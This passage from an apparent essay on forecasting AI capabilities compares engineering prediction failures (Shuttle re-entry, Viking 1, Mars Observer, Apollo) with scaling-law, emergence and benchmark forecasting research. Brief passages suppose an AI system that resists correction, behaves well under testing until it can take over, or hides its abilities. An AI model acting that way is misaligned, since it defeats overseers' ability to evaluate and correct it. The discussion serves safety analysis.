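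The cause was that at such speeds the air around the Shuttle gets so hot that its molecules break apart, which lowered the pressure under the rear of the craft. Conventional wind tunnels did not reproduce this effect, and Young and colleagues admit that before the flight no theory could predict it accurately either. Brauckmann and colleagues later reproduced it in a tunnel filled with a heavy gas. Thirteen years after the flight, Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene (1994) calculated the flap angle to within 10% in *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap*.

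The engineers knew beforehand that hot air would have some effect, but their data were too uncertain to correct the forecast, so they widened its allowance for error. Gamble, Cooke and colleagues describe in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties* how NASA set these allowances. A team compared wind-tunnel predictions for earlier aircraft with how those aircraft had flown, and used the differences to estimate how wrong the Shuttle's predictions might be. For steering, the engineers tried bad combinations of errors in almost 600 simulator runs with pilots, which exposed several serious problems and led NASA to change the control system. For pitch, NASA placed the centre of gravity where the control surfaces could balance the craft even if the forecast was well off. It also made the first re-entry as gentle as possible. During that re-entry, the body flap had to tilt twice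 as far as planned, and it had enough travel to do so.

### Two Mars probes and the moon landing

Yudkowsky uses two NASA probes to argue that careful preparation does not remove the difficulty of having one attempt. One of them, Viking 1, had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in November 1982. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the remote corrections NASA had designed it to accept.

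A reader of Yudkowsky's account objected that the engineers had written the faulty update on Earth, where better checking could have caught it. That seems right, and it makes Viking 1 a weak example of something nobody could have tested. It better illustrates a safeguard that depends on the thing it is meant to repair. Developers who plan to correct an AI system after deployment have a similar problem if the system can resist correction.

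NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when engineers prepared the engine for use. The chemistry was familiar, and NASA could test equipment in a vacuum on Earth, but it had not reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

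Carlsmith's example of a hard thing done right the first time is the moon landing, which NASA had rehearsed in unusual detail. Apollo 8 carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. Apollo 9's crew flew the lunar lander in Earth orbit the following March, and in May Apollo 10's crew took one to about 15 kilometres above the Moon's surface. Uncrewed Surveyor probes had already landed and shown that the ground would bear the probes' weight. When Apollo 11 launched in July 1969, the only steps no crew had tried were the last part of the descent, the landing and the take-off. Neil Armstrong had to fly past a field of boulders to find a safe spot, and he had enough fuel to do it. NASA could test the journey in stages because a crew could turn back just above the surface, whereas a Shuttle crew could not stop halfway through re-entry.

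### When a prediction can replace a test

These cases suggest five conditions that make it reasonable to rely on a prediction.

1. Engineers have a theory of the mechanism that lets them calculate what will happen in new conditions.
2. They have tested the parts separately and know how the parts affect one another.
3. The machine will operate inside the range of conditions that the tests covered.
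4. The margin for error is larger than the error in the prediction.
5. The object does not react to being tested.

A project can sometimes make up for a weakness in one condition with strength in another. The space shuttle *Columbia* flew outside the tested range during early re-entry and landed safely because its margin was large enough. But if an object behaves differently under test, both the tests of its parts and the estimates of its margin become less reliable.

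Each condition involves judgement. A theory can be correct and still leave out the process that matters, as probably happened with Mars Observer. Its engineers understood the physics well but had to decide which processes to calculate. The uranium bomb was easier to predict because few things had to happen for it to work.

Engineers who test each part separately still have to predict how the parts will interact. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and no project tests every combination, so engineers have to decide which pairs matter. *Columbia* swung sideways much more than expected during its first banking manoeuvre. Gamble and colleagues trace this mainly to a wrong prediction of how firing the steering jets would make it roll. NASA had studied the jets and the airflow together in wind tunnels but had still mispredicted their combined effect.

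A system can also behave unexpectedly within its tested range, because there may be gaps between the tests. By January 1980, just over a year before its first launch, the Space Shuttle had been through the largest wind-tunnel programme the United States had ever undertaken. That month, researchers at NASA's Langley centre ran a test for another purpose and found that the Shuttle's stability at six times the speed of sound, well inside the range already covered, was very different from the prediction. Earlier tests had mostly turned the model sideways in steps of two degrees, and never less than one, but the behaviour could change within half a degree. Simulations showed that the Shuttle could lose control if it reversed its bank at that speed under certain conditions, so NASA changed the flight path to avoid this.

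To choose a margin, engineers must estimate how wrong their own forecast could be. Gamble and colleagues call the process "very subjective", because the team had to decide which earlier aircraft were similar enough to the Shuttle and how to draw a curve through the differences. The Shuttle team at least had earlier aircraft to compare, whereas Bravo's designers were using a new fuel. Even if Bravo's designers had allowed for an explosion 50% larger than their highest forecast, they would have expected at most 10.5 megatons.

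Uranium does not react to being tested, and the Moon's gravity was the same for Apollo 10 as for Apollo 11. But an opponent in war can react to preparations, as the French learned with the Maginot Line, and some machines can react to a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Developers could not safely use that method on an AI system that behaves well until it is able to take over.

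This condition matters less if developers forecast only that a model will be too weak to do serious damage. That forecast depends mainly on the theory, the tested range and the margin, although it might also be wrong because the model hid its ability.

### Failures are easier to remember

A defender of prediction can object that such cases are a biased sample. Engineers routinely put new bridges and engines into service after tests that do not reproduce every condition of use, and historians rarely write about the ones that work. If 20 of 1,000 first uses fail, and historians describe every failure but only one in 49 successes, the record will contain 20 failures and 20 successes. A reader might then guess that prediction fails half the time, when the true figure is 2%.

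The Shuttle gives this objection some support. Young and colleagues found excellent agreement between forecast and flight under most conditions on the first four flights. The ascent also went very nearly as predicted, according to NASA's *STS 1 Symposium Presentation Material*. The significant errors were mostly in early re-entry, where the engineers already knew their methods were weak. This is encouraging because forecasters who know where a forecast is unreliable can add margin there, though the designers of Bravo apparently did not know where theirs was unreliable.

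Because of this bias, these cases cannot show how often predictions fail, for AI or anything else. The bias affects the list of conditions less, because one well-understood failure is enough to show that a condition can matter. Successes can also mislead, by hiding errors in the predictions. FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight* reports that when *Columbia*'s boosters lit, a pressure wave pushed the body flap well past the point at which its hydraulics should have been damaged. The flap still worked two days later, when the crew had to move it twice as far as predicted.

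## Scaling laws: predicting a model's loss before training it

The Space Shuttle's engineers used small models in wind tunnels to forecast how the full-sized craft would fly. Developers of language models similarly train a series of small models, measure how well each one predicts text, and fit a curve to the results to predict how well a much larger model should do. The formula for the curve is called a scaling law. Developers have tested this forecasting method more thoroughly than most, so it is a good place to start assessing premise 1, that they can estimate a new system's abilities in advance.

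A scaling law usually forecasts a model's average error, or loss. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Averaging over a large amount of text gives the model's loss, in units called nats. The loss can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody could be sure how a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" will continue.

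### Fitting the curve and extending it

Suppose three training runs, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, end with losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. (These numbers are invented.) The improvement halves, from 0.8 to 0.4. If it keeps halving, the next two runs will end at 1.9 and 1.8, and no amount of computing power will bring the loss below 1.7. As a formula,

$$L(C) = 1.7 + 1.6\,C^{-0.3},$$

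where $C$ is the computing power as a multiple of the smallest run. The second term is a power law, which means that it contains $C$ raised to a fixed power. The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, the part that comes from the unpredictability of the text. To fit such a law, a computer searches for the constants that bring the curve closest to the measured losses. To extrapolate, the forecaster puts in a larger $C$.

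A forecaster who left out the irreducible loss might assume that every tenfold increase cuts the loss by 16%, as the last one did. The forecast for 10,000 times the smallest run would then be 1.48 instead of 1.8. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows the same error with real models. It fits laws to the five smallest models in the public Pythia family and extends them to a model about nine times larger than the largest of them. Without an irreducible term, the forecast is half a nat too low.

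### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the method famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, from just 768 up to 1.5 billion. The loss fell along smooth power laws as they increased the parameters, the training data or the computing power, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

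Kaplan and colleagues also used their laws to recommend that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers went on to build very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when the computing budget grows tenfold. Kaplan's team had used mostly smaller models. It had also given every run the same schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training, which made shorter runs look worse than they could have been. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computing budget as Gopher,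 an existing model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A trend can therefore be smooth over a huge range and still lead to bad advice if all the runs behind it share the same flaw.

Their formula for the loss is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the final loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ the extra loss from its limited training. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ how quickly they shrink. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters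 and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

About 87% of this loss is irreducible. A developer can influence only the remaining 0.25 nats.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked these constants for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One reason was that $\beta$ had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which also made the constants look far more certain than they were. Error margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training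 runs. The new constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

| | Published constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Irreducible share | 87% | 92% |
| Total with ten times the parameters and ten times the data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

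The two versions give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but different estimates of how much further loss can fall. For the larger model in the last row, which would need 100 times the computing power, the published constants give a predicted loss of 1.814. That is below the re-estimate's irreducible loss of 1.817, which is the lowest loss any model could reach under that version.

The table also shows why a small percentage error in the predicted loss can be misleading. With the published constants, a forecaster who expected no improvement from 100 times the computing power would be wrong by only 7%.

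### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known demonstration that such forecasts can work. The company fitted a curve with an irreducible term to the losses of models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI very accurately forecast the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

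OpenAI also forecast something closer to an ability, the rate at which GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't forecast the abilities a safety team would most like to know about, which are those that small models lack completely.

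In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was a sensible decision when its outcome suggests the opposite, for example when somebody made a bad bet and won. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

The loss forecast is impressive for how far it extrapolates, but it covers only one training run. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, data and computing power, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

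### How far small experiments reach

Researchers have since tested long extrapolations publicly. The Marin community's *Delphi* series consists of 88 training runs that used the same recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting the losses of the seven largest runs from the 81 smaller ones. The largest run used 333 times as much computing power as the largest run in the fit. The Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain fit of the Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149. A machine-learning method did best, with an average error of 0.009, though its error on the largest run was 0.032. Outside language modeling, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports forecasts within 1% for particle-physics models that used up to 113 times as much computing power as those in the fit.

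Forecasts become less certain the further they extrapolate, because a small mistake in the exponent adds to the error with every further factor of ten in computing power. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula fits the data used to derive it well, but its forecasts get worse as the gap in computing power between those training runs and the predicted one grows.

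Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how small the models used to fit a scaling law can be. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they fitted laws to models with between 4 and 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The accuracy of the laws depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, they tried for each model size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, with 64 a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Earlier researchers who found that small models follow no reliable law had probably tuned them too little.

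Even with careful tuning, the forecasts held over only about one order of magnitude in model size. Lourie and colleagues found that beyond that range, the forecast depends mainly on the irreducible loss, and their estimates of it varied widely from one sample of runs to another. This happens because a small difference in one run's loss can cause a larger difference in the estimate. In the invented example from earlier, if the third run had ended at 2.12 instead of 2.10, the estimated irreducible loss would rise from 1.70 to 1.78, a change four times as large.

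This uncertainty can change which model design looks better at large scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the standard design that differ in where they place a rescaling step. If each version can have its own irreducible loss, the extrapolated curves cross and the version that trails at first eventually reaches a lower loss, but if both must share the same irreducible loss, it never catches up. The irreducible loss is easier to estimate once the curve flattens in larger runs, which may be why the Delphi forecast could extend further.

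### Reinforcement learning

All these laws describe pre-training, but much of what current models can do comes from the reinforcement learning that follows it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) looking for a law for this stage. They measured the share of unseen mathematics problems that a model solved, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

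$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}.$$

$R_0$ is the share solved at the start, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the training method approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $b$ sets the steepness of the rise. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and forecast the second half closely. Such a forecast can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it gives much less warning than the GPT-4 forecast did, because the developer must already have done half of the training.

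The ceiling also depends on details of the method. Storing some numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Methods that did better than others at small compute budgets sometimes did worse at large ones.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the S-shaped curve with one that has no ceiling, in which every doubling of computing power brings the same gain. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes steady growth of the second kind. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, where the curves were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued to step 350, nearly twice the computing power. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, but progress levelled off when the training also included programming, so the first 200 steps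 were not enough to tell whether a ceiling was near. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

A longer extrapolation has succeeded in computer games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two games and forecast how well agents would play if given up to 100 times more computing power. The average game score was too irregular to extrapolate, so they compared agents with each other and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. In one game, ten times the computing power added about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent would beat the weaker one about 80% of the time. In the other game, the best model size did not always grow with computing power. The researchers suspect that an agent that improves at one part of the game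 collects mostly experience of that part and stalls on the rest. They argue there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every environment.

### Computing power at the time of use

Users can also improve a finished model's results by using more computing power on each task, either to let it think for longer or to let it try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check which one worked, as an attacker trying to break into a computer often can.

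Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a law to this effect at Apple. If $Q$ is the share of programming problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts after training with computing power $C$, their formula is

$$\log(-\log Q) = \log A + \alpha \log C + \beta \log k + \delta \log C \,\log k.$$

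The last term lets the value of extra attempts depend on the amount of training, and in their data extra attempts helped better-trained models more. They fitted the law to runs with smaller training budgets and at most 32 attempts. Its forecasts for the runs they had held back were off by about 8% of the true value on average. The law covers separate attempts at short problems, so it doesn't predict what a team of agents could do by working together for a day.

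A forecast of success on a single attempt can also miss how reinforcement learning changes success over many attempts. On the planning puzzle BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. On a mathematics competition, the same training raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts.

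Another reason longer thinking is hard to forecast is that models can change how they do it. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalised long thinking. On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with much shorter reasoning, and later lengthened its reasoning again to improve further.

### Why a new recipe needs a new law

A training recipe is everything a developer chooses apart from the scale, including the data, the model's design and the way it learns. The constants of a scaling law summarise the combined effect of these choices. They don't show how much each choice contributed, so a developer can't use them to predict what will happen if one choice changes. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on how they had split text into tokens and had no fundamental meaning. A scaling law contains no theory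 of how a model learns that is comparable to the nuclear theory physicists at Los Alamos could use to work out how a different metal would affect a bomb.

The same type of formula may still fit a new training method, but with different constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the Chinchilla formula to diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time. The best exponents were similar. But for a given compute budget, these models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's constants imply, a difference that could be found only by training models with the new method.

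Meta spent nine months changing its pre-training recipe for Muse Spark, and found that it could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. Suppose a new recipe made a training run perform as well as Chinchilla's formula predicts for a run with ten times the computing power. A scaling law fitted to the old recipe would forecast a loss of 1.94, but the model would reach about 1.86. That error is more than four times the average error of the Delphi team's forecast, and the model would be stronger than expected.

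Developers can deal with this by training a few small models with the new recipe and fitting a new law, as Meta did, but only once the recipe exists. Anyone forecasting models two years ahead also has to guess how fast recipes will improve.

### What a loss forecast adds to premise 1

A scaling law supports premise 1 when the developer keeps the training recipe fixed. The developer can use it to forecast the loss before the expensive run begins, sometimes to within a few hundredths of a nat at hundreds of times the tested computing power. The forecast shows roughly how much a larger budget will reduce the loss. If the loss departs from the predicted curve during training, engineers have a reason to stop and find out why.

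The forecast doesn't cover what later training and heavier use will add to the model, or what a model with the forecast loss will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. A developer could therefore predict a new model's abilities from those of an older model with the same loss. But no such older model exists if the new model will have a lower loss than any before it.

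Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide large changes in a rare subject. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from detailed instructions for growing dangerous viruses, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1 nats. The model now predicts those tokens much better, but this improvement lowers its overall loss by only 0.00002 nats, about 1/900 of the Delphi forecast's average error.

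## From loss to abilities: emergence and benchmark prediction

A developer who has forecast a model's loss still has to work out what a model with that loss will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this is difficult because loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Their clearest example is three-digit addition, where versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

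The paper reports a similar pattern for DeepMind's model Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Every version of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where random guessing would score 25%. The full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%.

Loss can stay smooth through such a change because any one task contributes little to the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for one day than for a season. They warn that harmful abilities might appear the same way. A developer who extrapolated from small models would then wrongly expect the next model to be harmless, and premise 1 would fail for the abilities that matter most.

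### What counts as emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance and then rises well above it.

One of Wei and colleagues' tasks consists of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations, which researchers count to measure computing power). Google's LaMDA models reached the same turning point only at about $10^{23}$ FLOPs, five times as much. Wei and colleagues conclude that the turning point for an ability isn't fixed, and that better training data, for example, could lower it. A forecaster therefore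 can't apply the turning point for one company's models to another's.

People can also misjudge why scores stay flat as models grow. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's basic design was the cause and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much computing power used in training.

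The benefit of a prompting or training technique can also emerge only at scale. Asking a model to write out its intermediate reasoning did not beat ordinary prompting until training reached about $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with about 100 billion. Another team soon got this to work in smaller models of a different type. So a developer who tests a technique only on small models may wrongly conclude that it is useless.

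### The objection that harsh scoring creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that much of this abruptness comes from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give full marks for a completely correct answer and none for a nearly correct one, so steady improvement can look like a sudden change.

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^{10}$.

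| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The left-hand column shows steady progress throughout, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would think that the model could hardly do the task at all and then quickly mastered it. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden. A model with a step success rate of 0.6 has about a 54% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks, even though it has some ability.

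Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same effect from a scaling law. If a model with $N$ parameters has a loss per token of $(N/c)^{-\alpha}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants, its probability of getting an answer of $L$ tokens entirely right is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-L\,(N/c)^{-\alpha}}.$$

The loss falls smoothly as $N$ grows, but accuracy on long answers stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue.

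"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method explains sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers showed performance improving smoothly with model size. When whole answers were still marked right or wrong, but with many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the abilities listed as emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match a given text exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

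Schaeffer and colleagues also created the effect of a sudden new ability on purpose. They used a family of small image models that got steadily better with size at reproducing pictures, but counted a picture as reproduced only if the error fell below a chosen cutoff. By this measure, the larger models suddenly acquired an ability that the smaller ones lacked.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously claims to explain some of the reported cases, and explicitly does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

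### What gentler scoring leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete at best, because harsh scoring of final answers doesn't explain why the intermediate steps get better, and because abilities also emerge on tasks where the model only has to choose between options. The Stanford group can answer that choosing an option is also scored as all or nothing. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval. It replaces the usual score with two continuous ones, the probability the model gives to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level.

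*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, takes a position between the two sides. The way tasks are scored explains some reported cases of emergence, but researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal representations during single training runs. Nobody can yet tell in general which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

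If an ability does appear at a particular loss, a loss forecast could show when it will arrive, but only after some model has crossed that threshold, because its location is unknown until then.

### When only the whole task counts

Even if scoring fully explained the jumps, they could still surprise a developer, because some harsh scoring rules match real consequences. If an attack on a computer network needs ten successful steps, it does its full damage only if every step works, so a rise from 11% to 90% in the chance of completing all ten is a real increase in danger. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a task depends on what people care about.

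Their argument suggests that developers could avoid the surprise by measuring the success rate on each step. A developer who saw that rate rise from 0.7 to 0.8 could work out that the whole task would soon be feasible. But the developer would need to know the steps, and a small error in forecasting success on each step becomes a large error in forecasting success on the task. If the forecast for each of ten steps is 0.90 and the true rate is between 0.87 and 0.93, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. For a task of 100 steps, success rates of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 per step give overall rates of 13%, 37% and 61%.

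The steps may not be independent either. If a model learned to detect and fix half of its failed steps, its success rate would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 per step, and from 11% to 35% on the whole task, even if it were no better at getting a step right on the first try.

Repeated attempts can also make a model dangerous well before its single-attempt success rate rises steeply. A model with a 0.7 chance of success at each step completes the ten-step task only 3% of the time, but an attacker with 100 independent attempts has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

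### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

Scores on multiple-choice exams are hard to forecast, even though they seem easier than long tasks because the model has to produce only one answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* "Downstream" refers to scores on actual tasks, as opposed to loss. For five families of public models and twelve widely used multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), they traced each question through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

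The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. On a typical benchmark of school science questions, this probability rose dependably with computing power, and the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions (1 would be perfect). The next stage considers only the options on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, after which only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. The last stage marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability, which weakened the correlation further.

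Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a developer has to forecast the probability a model will give each wrong option as well as the correct one. On a question with four options, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 will answer correctly if it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly among the wrong options (0.2 each), but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. As models grow, they usually give more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one, probably because they learn what a plausible answer looks like. The amount varies by orders of magnitude from question to question.

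Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options can change the mark on one question without any opposite change elsewhere. Although the 2023 paper recommended continuous scores for forecasting, switching to the Brier score doesn't solve the problem either, because it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A continuous score can make a curve smoother without making it much easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

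Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, gathered existing data on attempts to predict task scores from loss. They found that the scores closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues mention tasks on which models get worse as they grow, and others on which they get worse and then recover. They suspect that task scores combine the tuning problems of several stages of training.

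The 39% figure is discouraging for anyone who wants one simple law for every task, but it applies to only one type of law, and researchers have since done better with other methods.

### Forecasting scores directly

Many earlier forecasters had worked in two stages, predicting the loss from computing power and then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues skipped the loss. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and found that on twelve benchmarks the share of correct answers $Q$ followed

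$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first subtract the effect of guessing, so a score of 40% on questions with four options counts as $(0.40-0.25)/0.75 = 0.2$.

This is close to the formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to explain emergence away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $-\log Q$ starts at 4.8 and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. The share of correct answers then rises from 0.8% to 9%, 30%, 55%, 74% and 86%. The first few numbers look much like GPT-3's addition scores, but a forecaster who knew $A$ and $\alpha$ would have expected all of them.

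Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to their smaller runs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with errors of 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When they compared methods, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 for the two-stage methods. One two-stage method sometimes matched the data used for fitting more closely but still extrapolated worse, because the error in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

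Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of computing power, which varies by task. Like OpenAI's method for GPT-4, the law therefore can't predict that an ability is about to appear when test scores don't yet show it. Training data also matters. When the researchers trained models on ordinary web text alone, programming and maths scores stayed near chance, while the law still held for general knowledge.

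In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores instead of using a formula. The network takes a model's scores during the first 20% of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens in a sample of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then tested it on other runs, including those of models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different basic design.

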